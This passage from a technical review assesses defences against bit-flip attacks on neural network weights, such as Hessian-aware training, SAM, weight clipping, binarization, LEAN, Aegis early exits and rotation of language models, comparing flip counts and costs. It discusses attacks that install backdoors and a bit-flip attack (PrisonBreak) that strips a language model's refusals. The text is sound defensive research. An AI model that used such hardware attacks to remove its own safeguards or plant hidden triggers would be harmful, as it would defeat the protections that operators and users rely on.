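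In 2026 the work appeared in a journal under a new title, *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters*. Its abstract contains the same main claim as the 2025 version, that the method reduces by 20% to 50% the number of bits that each cause a relative accuracy drop of 90% to 100% when flipped individually.

### Results for single flips

In the 2025 version, Pranto and colleagues used software to flip one bit at a time in the 32-bit weights of five image classifiers, and counted the erratic parameters. BaseNet and LeNet are small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny were trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. DeiT-tiny is a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use.

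| Network | Bits tested per weight | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, Hessian-aware | Erratic parameters, normal training | Erratic parameters, Hessian-aware | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseNet | All 32 | 98.73% | 98.66% | 48.27% | 38.83% | 20% |
| LeNet | All 32 | 99.61% | 98.91% | 46.57% | 34.59% | 26% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 exponent bits | 92.43% | 93.68% | 40.12% | 33.60% | 16% |
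| ResNet50 | Top exponent bit | 76.13% | 75.09% | 43.35% | 36.59% | 16% |
| DeiT-tiny | Top exponent bit | 72.19% | 71.93% | 43.67% | 36.84% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Pranto and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction of about 6% to 12%, but these are percentage points. The 20% to 50% in the abstract is a different measure, a relative reduction that covers only the bits that do the most damage.

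The reduction in severe failures is more encouraging than the reduction in erratic parameters. In ResNet50, the number of parameters with a bit flip that destroys more than 90% of the accuracy fell by about half. Some of the damage became milder instead of disappearing, since more parameters caused accuracy drops of 5% to 10%.

The reduction in erratic parameters makes little difference to an attacker who can keep trying. If the attacker can flip the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen ResNet50 weight, as in the GPUHammer experiments, the published shares of erratic parameters imply that hitting one takes an average of 2.3 attempts after normal training and 2.7 after Hessian-aware training. The chance that a random fault flips the top exponent bit of an erratic parameter falls from about 1.35% to 1.14%.

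Pranto and colleagues limited the tests because checking every bit of ResNet-18 would have taken 503 days. For ResNet50, they tested a random half of the weights in the convolutional layers, which process the image, and all the weights in the final layer, which chooses the class. The limit on bits probably has little effect, because in both digit classifiers, where they tested all 32 bits of each weight, the top exponent bit accounted for more than 90% of the harmful flips.

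The ResNet50 figures are inconsistent. After normal training, the erratic share is 38.23% in the convolutional layers and 37.59% in the final layer, so the average cannot be 43.35%. The published counts give about 38% before and 32% after. The relative reduction is still 16%, so the error affects the estimate of how vulnerable the network is more than that of how much the method helps.

Pranto and colleagues call the differences in accuracy negligible. ResNet-18 became more accurate, but ResNet50 lost 1.04 percentage points, which an operator may consider a large loss for a 16% reduction in erratic parameters. LeNet lost only 0.7 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 0.39% to 1.09%.

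Some of the improvement could also come from the optimizer or extra training rather than the penalty. For the digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, normal training used stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of following the gradient, while Hessian-aware training used RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The normal ResNet50 appears to be a public pretrained network, which Pranto and colleagues fine-tuned with RMSProp to produce the Hessian-aware version.

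The ResNet50 results by layer do not show whether the penalty or the fine-tuning itself reduced the share of erratic parameters. The penalty used only the final layer's curvature, yet the share fell by 6.04 percentage points in the convolutional layers and 5.40 in the final layer. The final layer's curvature depends on the values it receives, so the penalty can also change earlier layers. Fine-tuning without the penalty could change them too. Separating the two effects requires a control with the same optimizer and amount of fine-tuning but no penalty.

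### Results for chosen flips

Pranto and colleagues also ran Rakin and colleagues' gradient-guided attack on quantized weights, using the attack's original settings for ImageNet networks. Reducing ResNet-18 to 0.1% accuracy took 13 bit flips after normal training and 31 after Hessian-aware training. For ResNet-50, the number rose from 11 to 29.

These improvements are larger than those for single flips, as the expansion would suggest, because quantization limits how far a flip can move a weight. They also fit an earlier observation by Rakin and colleagues that networks with flatter loss surfaces need more flips. The exact ratio is uncertain because Pranto and colleagues give only one count for each network, and counts can vary between attacks. Rakin and colleagues needed between 7 and 17 flips in five attacks on one small network, though the rise from 13 to 31 is larger than that spread.

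Requiring 30 flips makes an attack slower but not impossible. The 2025 paper argues that Rowhammer attacks on well-protected memory usually produce fewer than 10 to 20 flips. The later PrisonBreak attack needed an average of 22 chosen flips per model and succeeded on a GPU with ECC turned off.

Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, report a less favourable result, in which Hessian-aware training did not reduce the share of highly sensitive weights. They compared it with other methods, including their own, on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. To estimate the damage from flipping a weight's leading bit, they multiplied the slope of the loss along that weight by the distance the flip moves it. They then set a threshold that 1.00% of the weights exceeded after normal training. After Hessian-aware training, 1.01% exceeded it.

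This estimate uses the slope and ignores the curvature, so it could miss a benefit of Hessian-aware training. Rahaman and Bhunia also ran the gradient-guided attack, actually changing the weights. They assumed that an error-correcting code repaired any flip in the most sensitive 1% of each network's weights, and let the attacker choose among the rest. Both the normal network and the Hessian-aware one fell to chance accuracy by 300 flips. Their own method kept the network at 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs and after 500 in two of them.

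This doesn't directly contradict the rise from 13 to 31 flips, because the attack on the ImageNet networks had no code to overcome. Knowing that accuracy had fallen to chance by 300 flips also doesn't show whether the Hessian-aware network withstood more flips than the normal one before failing. Rahaman and Bhunia were also testing a competing method. But their comparison is the closest thing to an independent test of Hessian-aware training, and it gives no sign that flatness protects a network from hundreds of chosen flips.

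Rahaman and Bhunia's experiments also suggest a reason. The damage from a flip depends on both how sensitive the weight is and how far the flip moves it. In 8-bit networks, most of their improvement came from limiting that distance by reducing the largest weights in each layer. When they only lowered the slopes of the most sensitive weights, the estimated damage fell but the actual damage did not. A curvature penalty has a similar weakness, since it doesn't directly limit how far a flip moves a weight.

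That finding also affects how to interpret flip counts, because an attack that ranks bits by gradient may miss damaging bits if training has made their gradients small. The attack then needs more flips, but one that searches differently might not. A stronger test of Hessian-aware training would include an adaptive attacker who tries flips directly or ranks bits another way.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

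Most methods that look for flat valleys aim to improve accuracy on new data. The best known is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM minimises the highest loss within a short distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) for all changes ε of length at most ρ

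Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM estimates it with one step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient. It calculates a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. Each training step therefore needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

The distance ρ limits the combined change to all the weights. With ρ = 0.3 and 11 million weights, an equal change to every weight would be about 0.00009. SAM can concentrate more of the change in a few weights, but no single weight can move by more than 0.3. In the 8-bit example above, a single flip moves a weight by 0.504, which is beyond that limit.

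Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, measured how well networks trained with SAM tolerate larger errors. Their focus was analog chips, which store weights as physical quantities that are never exact, so they added random noise to all the weights instead of flipping bits. The noise level is relative to the largest weight in each filter, a small group of weights within a layer. They compared SAM with ordinary training and with training that adds random noise to the weights. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 with 100 classes.

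| Training | No noise | Noise level 2% | Noise level 5% | Noise level 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31% | 77.24% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 79.12% | 66.51% | 52.93% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34% | 71.04% | 50.85% | 19.02% |
| Random noise during training, level 8% | 77.05% | 76.24% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

SAM gave the best accuracy at a noise level of 2%, but training with random noise worked better at 5% and 7%. Increasing ρ to prepare for larger errors made SAM worse. Jacobson and colleagues found that a large ρ quickly pushes training into a part of the surface that is flat but still has a high loss, where the gradients are so small that training makes little further progress. Gradually increasing ρ from a small value raised SAM's accuracy at the 7% level to 60.24%, but the same approach raised the accuracy of noise training to 65.27%.

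Flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by just over 100% of the layer's largest weight, about 14 times the highest noise level in the table. The noise results don't translate directly to bit flips, because the noise affects every weight and a flip affects only one. But they show that flatness near the trained weights gives limited protection against larger changes.

*FAT-RABBIT* combines training for resistance to bit-flip attacks with M-SAM, a version of SAM designed for the large changes that flips cause. According to its abstract, the combination makes networks more robust without extra hardware.

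### AdaHessian, HERO and the role of flatness

Pranto and colleagues compared Hessian-aware training to SAM and to two methods that use the Hessian directly. One of the two, AdaHessian, uses random vectors of +1 and −1 to estimate the curvature along each weight, and takes smaller steps where the curvature is high. This helps training reach a low point in the loss efficiently, but the method does not favor flatter ones.

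Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) designed HERO to flatten the loss surface by reducing the Hessian's eigenvalues, so that a network tolerates any change in its weights up to a fixed size. Quantization causes one such change by rounding the weights. HERO improved accuracy after quantization at every precision they tested.

According to Pranto and colleagues, none of these methods much improved resilience to bit flips. For SAM and HERO, this fits the argument about distance, because they prepare a network for small or bounded changes and an exponent flip is neither. SAM's benefits for compression are consistent with this, since *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) also links flat valleys to networks that are easier to compress.

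But the comparison also raises a problem for Hessian-aware training. If flatness protects against bit flips, HERO should help too, because it also reduces curvature. Perhaps HERO doesn't flatten the surface enough, since plots by Pranto and colleagues show their method flattening LeNet's loss surface more than HERO does, especially in the layers near the output. These plots, however, show the loss as all the weights in a layer move in two random directions, which is very different from one weight becoming enormous.

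Hessian-aware training may help for a reason other than flatness. An enormous weight does little harm if ReLU replaces its result with zero or if its input is usually zero. Training that produces more such weights would reduce the erratic share without any direct connection to curvature, and changing the optimizer could have the same effect. Researchers could test this by comparing how often ReLU blocks the enlarged values in the two kinds of network.

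Hessian-aware training does seem to help with some smaller changes. When Pranto and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 4-bit weights, the Hessian-aware version kept 90.26% accuracy, compared with 88.01% for the normal one. But the Hessian-aware LeNet was less accurate than the normal one at 4 bits, at 97.37% compared with 98.70%.

### The cost of training

Hessian-aware training doesn't add time or memory at inference, because the finished model has the same size and structure. The developer does all the extra work during training, and the operator can load the model on existing machines. Pranto and colleagues present this as an advantage over hardware defences, which they say few operators have adopted.

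Applying the method to the whole network made training take four to six times as long for the digit classifiers and nearly ten times as long for ResNet-18. Most of the extra time goes into calculating the trace and the eigenvalues. For larger networks, Pranto and colleagues reduced the extra time by applying the method only to the layers nearest the output. They chose these layers because earlier research had found them the most vulnerable to bit errors. The table gives the time for one epoch, a single pass through the training data.

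| Network | Layers in the penalty | Seconds per epoch | Compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 36 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Last two | 43 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Last four | 78 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-18 | All | 342 | 9.4 |
| ResNet50 | None | 7,276 | 1.0 |
| ResNet50 | Last one | 8,647 | 1.2 |
| ResNet50 | Last two | 10,135 | 1.4 |
| ResNet50 | Last four | 16,548 | 2.3 |

The paper reports that training with the penalty on ResNet50's last layer takes 1.18 times the resources of normal training, a manageable increase for a developer who is already fine-tuning a model. Each additional layer adds more, and penalizing all of ResNet50 would presumably require far more than the 2.3 times measured for four layers.

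### Language models

Pranto and colleagues did not test a language model. DeiT-tiny has the same general structure as one, but an 8-billion-weight model is more than a thousand times larger. Treating only the last layer may also save less in a language model. The last layer of ResNet50 has about 2 million weights, while the last layer of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has more than 500 million, because it calculates a score for each of about 128,000 tokens.

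The weight format also matters. In BF16, a bit flip can change a weight as much as in the 32-bit classifiers, so the expansion gives little reason to expect a flatter surface to protect the model. Flips cause smaller changes in an 8-bit model, but the SBFA experiments still found single flips that ruined most of the 8-bit language models tested. The image classifier results don't show whether a flatter surface would make those flips harmless.

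A model's loss surface can be flat for one loss and steep for another. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and a penalty based on that loss would reduce the effect of small weight errors on ordinary text. It might not protect refusals, which the PrisonBreak attack removed from Llama 2 7B while barely reducing its accuracy on ordinary tasks. To protect refusals, a developer would have to include them in the loss being flattened, then test the model with an attack that targets them.

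## Other ways to make weights less sensitive to errors

Hessian-aware training flattens the loss surface but doesn't limit how far a bit flip can move a weight. Several other methods limit this by restricting the values that weights can take. A developer can also train a network with corrupted weights or give it extra exits, and an operator can transform a finished model without retraining it.

### A narrower range of values

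Flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by slightly more than the size of the largest weight in its layer, so a narrower range of weights makes the change smaller. Reducing the largest weight from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the change from 0.504 to 0.0504.

Narrowing the range of a layer's weights helps only if its outputs don't shrink too. Dividing all the weights by ten also divides the output by ten, so a flip still changes the output by the same proportion. The benefit comes from using many weights of similar size instead of a few large ones. Suppose a neuron has 20 inputs, all equal to 1, and should produce an output of 1. If it has one weight of 0.5 and 19 smaller weights that add up to 0.5, flipping a leading bit changes the output by 0.504, or about half. If it has 20 weights of 0.05, the flip changes the output by 0.0504, or about 5%.

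*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) reports that networks use more of their weights when training keeps every weight within a fixed range, which is called weight clipping. Training rewards confident predictions, which require large outputs, and a network with small weights can produce large outputs only by using many of them. Consistent with this, networks were less robust when training included label smoothing, which discourages high confidence. Clipping adds almost no time to training.

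A single clipping limit for the whole network can be too tight for some layers and too loose for others. The longer follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), sets a separate limit for each layer, based on the range of that layer's weights in a network trained without clipping. *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges* (Chitsaz, 2023) introduces WCAT, which learns the ranges during training. In the related thesis, Chitsaz Zade Allaf (2023) describes how training shrinks each range while balancing robustness against performance.

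Rahaman and Bhunia retested WCAT on an 8-bit ResNet-18 with ten image classes. After 25 chosen bit flips, the WCAT network had 48% accuracy, compared with 11% for a normally trained one. After 100 flips, both were close to chance. They used their own training schedule instead of WCAT's original one, so the method might do better with its intended settings.

Storing weights with fewer bits doesn't narrow the range by itself. In a 4-bit layer, the leading bit counts for eight steps and the largest weight is seven steps, so flipping the leading bit changes a weight by 1.14 times the largest weight. A random flip is also twice as likely to hit a leading bit as in an 8-bit layer, because one bit in four is a leading bit rather than one in eight.

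### Binary and clustered weights

*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed binarization-aware training, which restricts each weight to two values, such as −1 and +1. A bit flip can then only switch a weight from one value to the other. If a neuron has 512 such weights and its inputs lie between −1 and 1, its output can be as large as 512. One flip changes the output by at most 2, or 0.4% of that maximum.

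He and colleagues also proposed a milder method called piecewise clustering. It adds a penalty to the loss that pulls the positive weights in each layer towards one value and the negative weights towards another. *ZeBRA* (2021), a paper about an attack on neural networks, explains that clustering leaves fewer weights near zero, which matters because the gradient-guided attack mostly turns small weights into very large ones.

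For example, suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.15 and most weights are close to −0.1 or 0.1. The software stores 0.1 as 85, and flipping the leading bit gives 85 − 128 = −43, or about −0.05. The weight now has the wrong sign, but its magnitude is about half what it was.

He and colleagues report that attackers needed 19.3 times as many flips to reduce a defended ResNet-20's accuracy on ten image classes below 11%, and 480.1 times as many for a defended VGG-11. The binary method loses more accuracy, about 4.1% according to earlier measurements cited in *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025). *RA-BNN* (2021) also makes the activations binary and adds channels to recover accuracy, which reduces the loss to about 2.9% according to the same measurements. Binary weights need an eighth of the memory of 8-bit weights, although the added channels use up some of that saving. The developer has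 to train the network from scratch.

Clustering reduces accuracy less. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), it lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%. In the same paper, doubling a network's width also meant that attacks had to flip more bits, but clustering worked better. The paper's own attack always succeeded against both defences.

Selective attacks make a network give a chosen wrong answer to certain inputs while most other answers stay correct. Binary and clustered weights protect much less well against them than against attacks on overall accuracy. *T-BFA* (2020) found that clustering about doubled the number of flips selective attacks needed and binarization raised it about fivefold, but the attacks still succeeded more than 97% of the time with tens of flips or fewer.

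Binarization can make a selective attack easier. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack that installs a backdoor, which makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer for any image containing a particular pattern. The attack needed 206 bit flips on the normal network and 50 on the binary one.

A binary network may still be harder to attack in real memory, because it is smaller. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) assumes that an attacker can flip at most one bit in each page of memory. A network of one million weights fills 245 4-kilobyte pages at 8 bits per weight but only 31 at one bit, so the attacker can flip at most 31 bits in the binary network. Under this limit, binarization stopped the paper's backdoor attack, but clustering, which leaves the network the same size, did not.

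The limit of one flip per page is less realistic now. On the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor study, with ECC off, the attack averaged about 1.4 flips per 4 kilobytes. A shortage of flippable cells would no longer protect a small binary network on such a card.

### Training with bit errors

A network can also learn to tolerate errors by encountering them in training. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* describes random bit-error training, which repeats the following steps for each batch of examples:

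1. The software clips the weights to their permitted range and quantizes them.
2. It copies the quantized weights and flips each bit of the copy with a small probability p.
3. It runs the examples through both versions of the network and adds the two losses.
4. It uses the combined loss to update the original weights, then discards the corrupted copy.

If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, an 8-bit weight has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one wrong bit. The flips differ in each training batch, so the network can't adapt to one pattern of errors. Some earlier methods trained a network on the errors measured in a particular chip. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* shows that such networks don't tolerate errors from other memory or at other voltages. A manufacturer using these methods would also have to measure every chip separately.

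The main aim of this work is to save energy by running chips at a lower voltage. Stutz's *Bit Error Robustness of DNNs* tests error rates from 0.01% to 2.5% of bits. With improved quantization, clipping and bit-error training, an 8-bit classifier misclassified 5.37% of images at a voltage that saved about 20% of the energy for each memory access. At a voltage that saved about 30%, it misclassified 6.18%.

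An error rate of 1% is about 250 times the highest rate in the GPUThor experiments. But a model that tolerates many random errors may still fail when an attacker chooses which few weights to corrupt.

Pourmehrani and colleagues designed *FAT-RABBIT*, another method in this group, for custom chips. They presented it at a conference in November 2024.

Training a network on manipulated inputs helps defend it against such inputs but may make weight errors more harmful. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*) trained small digit classifiers on images altered to deceive them. These networks began to lose accuracy with fewer failed weights than normally trained networks did. The failures set weights to zero instead of flipping bits, and results varied widely between runs, so it is uncertain whether the same holds for bit flips.

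### Penalizing the damage from a flip

LEAN, the method Rahaman and Bhunia published in 2026, doesn't inject errors. Instead, it adds their estimate of the damage from a flip, the slope of the loss times the distance the flip moves the weight, to the training objective:

training objective = ordinary loss + λ × (tail term + 100 × range term)

The tail term is the average estimated damage for the most sensitive 1% of weights. The range term penalizes weights that are larger than 99% of the weights in their layer, because a few very large weights make flips more harmful throughout the layer. If almost all the weights are below 0.1, reducing the few large ones from 0.5 to 0.1 means that a flip changes any weight by 0.101 instead of 0.504.

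The method fine-tunes a trained network for ten epochs. It computes the range term at every step. At every fourth step, it also reselects the most sensitive weights and calculates how to reduce their slopes, which requires differentiating a second time. This takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, or nine minutes for the smallest network on one GPU.

Rahaman and Bhunia applied LEAN to nine combinations of image classifier and dataset. It reduced the number of weights above the original sensitivity threshold by a factor of 5 to 13 and lowered accuracy by no more than 0.5 percentage points. They then flipped leading bits in one network to check the sensitivity estimates. Among the 100 most harmful weights they found, a flip raised the loss by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.031 before LEAN.

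Most of the remaining sensitive weights in that network were in its first few layers. Every image passes through these layers, and few of their weights have extreme values to reduce. This may explain why a larger λ brought little further improvement and eventually reduced accuracy.

The table gives the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 with ten classes after gradient-guided attacks. The last three columns assume that an error-correcting code repairs every flip in the most sensitive 1% of weights.

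| Training | 10 flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 200 flips, with code | 300 flips, with code | 500 flips, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41% | 11% | 10% | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| Piecewise clustering | 44% | 11% | 10% | 33% | 22% | 14% |
| WCAT | 80% | 48% | 18% | 95% | 94% | 75% |
| LEAN | 81% | 36% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Without the code, LEAN slows the attack only slightly, and WCAT does better after 25 and 50 flips. An attacker who can choose which 50 bits to flip still destroys the network. LEAN has an advantage when the code protects the most sensitive weights, because errors in the next most sensitive ones then do less damage. One of three LEAN networks also failed at 500 flips.

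LEAN's protection against selective attacks depends on the network. Thirty bit flips succeeded 95% of the time on the normal ten-class ResNet-18 and 45% of the time after LEAN, without a code. On a ResNet-18 with a thousand classes, they succeeded 96% of the time with or without LEAN. LEAN ranks weights by their effect on all classes together, so it can overlook weights that matter mainly for one class. It could also overlook the weights that control a language model's refusals, but Rahaman and Bhunia did not test this.

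In preliminary tests on three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, ten flips destroyed every model that had no code, with or without LEAN. With the code, results were mixed. Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 42 with LEAN and 122 without it after 50 flips, but 21 with LEAN and 12.5 without it after ten flips. LEAN did not help the largest model, probably because λ was too high for its size.

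### Early exits in Aegis

Aegis changes the network's structure to defend against selective attacks. Wang and colleagues attach small internal classifiers to the network's hidden layers, the layers between the input and the final answer. Each classifier can predict the answer from its layer's output. If a classifier is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers.

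Letting images leave the network early limits the effect of bit flips in a late layer. If 90% of images leave before the final layer, an attacker who changes only that layer can affect at most 10% of the answers. An attacker who knows where images usually leave could target an earlier layer instead, so Aegis chooses several internal classifiers at random for each image and uses the first one that is confident enough.

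Flips in an early layer can still affect all the exits after it, so Wang and colleagues also train the internal classifiers on simulated attacks. They copy the network and use gradients to choose the most damaging bits to flip in the copy. They then run the training images through both versions and train the internal classifiers to give the right answer in either case. The original network's weights stay the same, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it.

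Wang and colleagues tested Aegis on two image classifiers, ResNet-32 and VGG-16, with four datasets and three selective attacks. Aegis reduced the attacks' success rates by a factor of 5 to 10. One backdoor attack needed 35 times as many bit flips to reach a similar success rate. An attack on single images succeeded less than 4% of the time when it used about as many flips as it had without Aegis. The tests included adaptive attackers who knew everything about Aegis except its random choices. Yan and colleagues report that Aegis lowers accuracy by about 1.2%.

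Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, retested the method in a university course project and found several weaknesses. On handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, most images left a ResNet-32 through the first few exits. Predictable exits make it easier for an attacker to choose which layers to target. The even spread of exits that Wang and colleagues reported may therefore depend on harder images.

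Saragih and colleagues also questioned the value of training on simulated flips. They compared it with data augmentation, which trains the internal classifiers on rotated, shifted or blurred images, without flips. The table gives the success rate of a backdoor attack with up to 50 flips. In all four cases, the internal classifiers were trained on digits, even where the original network was trained on photographs.

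| Network | Original training | Internal classifiers only | With simulated flips | With data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Digits | 34.9% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| VGG-16 | Digits | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-32 | Photographs | 14.9% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16 | Photographs | 15.2% | 14.4% | 10.6% |

Data augmentation worked better than simulated flips in all four cases. Simulated flips also lowered accuracy on distorted images in three of the four cases, compared with internal classifiers alone. The largest drop was from 70.3% to 60.6%.

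The study is too small to be conclusive. Saragih and colleagues used only the version of the attack that ignores the defence. Most of the differences are small, and about 10% may be the lowest possible rate, since one digit in ten already belongs to the attacker's chosen class. They also did not attack the networks without Aegis, so the results don't show how much the exits help. But the results are a good reason to compare simulated flips with ordinary data augmentation, which is simpler.

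Extra exits could add many weights to a language model, because its last layer is so large. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, giving each of ten exits its own copy of that layer would add more than 5 billion weights, so the exits would probably have to share one.

### Rotating a finished model

*Rotated Robustness* changes a language model after training, without gradient descent. Liu and Chen developed it after investigating why a single bit flip can ruin an 8-bit model. In OPT-125M, they traced such failures to one position in a layer's input, where the value reached about 6 while most others were between −0.2 and 0.2. The layer multiplies each input value by a weight, so an error in a weight at this position does about 30 times as much damage as the same error elsewhere.

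The defence spreads the large value across many positions. Suppose X is the layer's input, W its weights and Y its output. Liu and Chen choose an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its overall length. Multiplying Q by its transpose Qᵀ gives the identity matrix, which has no effect, so:

Y = XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The operator calculates QᵀW once and stores it in place of the original weights. During inference, the software multiplies each input by Q before the layer uses it. The two changes cancel out, so the output stays the same.

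For example, a layer with inputs 6 and 0.2 and weights 0.1 and 0.3 outputs 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66. The simplest mixing step replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying this to the inputs and the weights changes the inputs to 4.38 and 4.10 and the weights to 0.283 and −0.141. The output is still 1.24 − 0.58 = 0.66, but an error that adds 0.5 to the first weight now changes it by 2.19, compared with 3 without mixing.

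Mixing more positions reduces the damage further. Spreading a value evenly across n positions divides its size by √n, so a value of 6 spread across 512 positions contributes about 0.27 to each. Other values can still add up at the same position, so the method doesn't guarantee a small input everywhere. To save time, the method mixes the positions with the largest values more thoroughly than the others.

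The output is exactly the same only before quantization. Rounding the rotated weights to 8 bits introduces small errors, as it does with the original weights.

### Results for rotated models

Liu and Chen tested eight language models with 125 million to 14 billion weights. They first repeated the random-error experiment on four models, running 1,000 trials on each and flipping three bits in every 10,000. Without the defence, Qwen2.5 7B failed (perplexity above 100) in 34 trials and the other three models failed once or twice each, while the rotated models never failed.

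Three of the models rarely failed even without rotation, so a count of zero failures with it is weak evidence, since their true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%. The worst perplexities are stronger evidence. They ranged from 153 to about 32,500 in the unprotected models and never exceeded 15.6 in the rotated ones.

The next test used a gradient-guided attack with access to the rotated weights. The unprotected models reached a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 bit flips. Rotated OPT-125M took 79 flips to reach that level, and rotated Qwen2.5 0.5B took 99. The other six rotated models stayed below it through all 100 flips. After the attack, rotated Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.5% on questions from four academic subjects, close to its score before the attack.

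Liu and Chen compared these results with QuaRot, a method that uses rotations to make low-bit quantization more accurate. QuaRot was not designed as a defence, but it worked nearly as well as *Rotated Robustness*. It failed earlier on the three smallest models, after 40 to 80 flips, and performed equally well on the other five. Operators who already use rotation-based quantization may therefore have some protection without knowing it.

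In another experiment, an attacker who knew the rotation tried to recreate three single-bit failures in the rotated models.

| Model | Perplexity before the flip | Perplexity after one flip | Flips to recreate the error, *Rotated Robustness* | Flips to recreate the error, QuaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 1,906 | 2,714 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 12,197 | 12,264 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 6,133 | 12,341 |

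The numbers are high because one wrong weight in the original model corresponds to small changes in hundreds or thousands of rotated weights. But an adaptive attacker has no reason to recreate the same error and could instead look for bits that do more damage in the rotated model. The gradient-guided attack is a better test of resistance to such an attacker, although another search method might find flips that it missed.

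Liu and Chen measured the costs on an NVIDIA H200 GPU that processed eight requests together, with prompts of about 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Added storage | Added time to read the prompt | Added time per generated token | QuaRot, added time to read the prompt | QuaRot, added time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.58% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 68.2% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.20% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
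| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 22.7% | 5.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.10% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

The extra storage holds the instructions for mixing each layer's inputs. Liu and Chen assume that an attacker cannot change these instructions, although they are in memory too. The method also does not protect the quantization step sizes, the token embedding table, or the normalization layers, so bit flips there can still do as much damage as before. Liu and Chen measured perplexity and accuracy, so it is unknown whether rotation makes it harder to attack a model's refusals.

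### Moving the vulnerable bits

ObfusBFA also protects a finished model without retraining. It inserts a random number of dummy operations, which shift the memory addresses of vulnerable bits without affecting the model's answers. A bit flip that an attacker prepared in advance then probably misses its target, as with HammerDodger's channel shuffling.

Yan and colleagues extend the protection to the software that runs the model. They examined 154,554 conditional jumps in a widely used mathematics library. These instructions decide which part of a program runs next. Reversing any one of 85 jumps lowered an image classifier's accuracy, and reversing any one of another 148 made the program crash or stall. A check on the weights would miss such changes because the weights stay correct.

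ObfusBFA relies on random bit flips being mostly harmless, which is a poor assumption for floating-point weights, as the GPUHammer results showed. If it shifts the weights by whole positions, the same memory cell may still hold the top exponent bit of another weight. It should work better with quantized weights, where fewer single-bit flips can do severe damage.

### Protection without retraining

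Rotation is partly a defence in the model and partly a defence in the machine. Like the training methods, it changes the weights so that errors do less harm, and it does not detect or repair flips. But an operator can apply it after the developer has finished, and it also requires changes to the software that runs the model. DeepNcode and SANAI, which store weights as codewords or hide check bits in them, also require changes to both the weights and the software.

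This matters for large language models because few operators can afford to retrain them. Binarization requires training from scratch. LEAN needs gradients for every weight, and computing them takes far more memory than running the model. Rahaman and Bhunia used a million tokens of text even for their small language models. Preparing a rotation only requires running the model on about 262,000 tokens and recording the largest input values. The operator needs the weights and some sample text, but not the original training data. A company that has fine-tuned a public model can therefore protect its version without the original developer's help.

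## What each kind of defence can and cannot stop

A defence can detect a wrong weight, correct it or tolerate it. Comparing a hash of the weights with the original hash, for example, can detect an error. ECC can correct a single flipped bit in a block. Hessian-aware training and rotation aim to make the model tolerant, so that it gives nearly the same answers despite a wrong weight.

### Outages and silent damage

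A check can stop a wrong answer from reaching the user, but the operator then has to reload the model or take it out of service. An attacker can therefore cause an outage by triggering the check repeatedly. DeepHammer flipped about one bit every five seconds. If every flip led to a two-second reload of a 70-gigabyte model, the service would spend 40% of its time reloading.

Correction avoids the outage as long as the error-correcting code can repair the errors. An error-tolerant model also keeps running, but only falling accuracy warns the operator, and wrong bits accumulate in memory until someone reloads the model. Hessian-aware training raised the number of targeted bit flips needed to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 13 to 31. At one flip every five seconds, the attack would take about two and a half minutes instead of one.

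### Five flips in ResNet50

If five random faults hit ResNet50's 32-bit weights, the chance that at least one flips the top exponent bit of an erratic parameter is 6.6% after normal training and 5.6% after Hessian-aware training.

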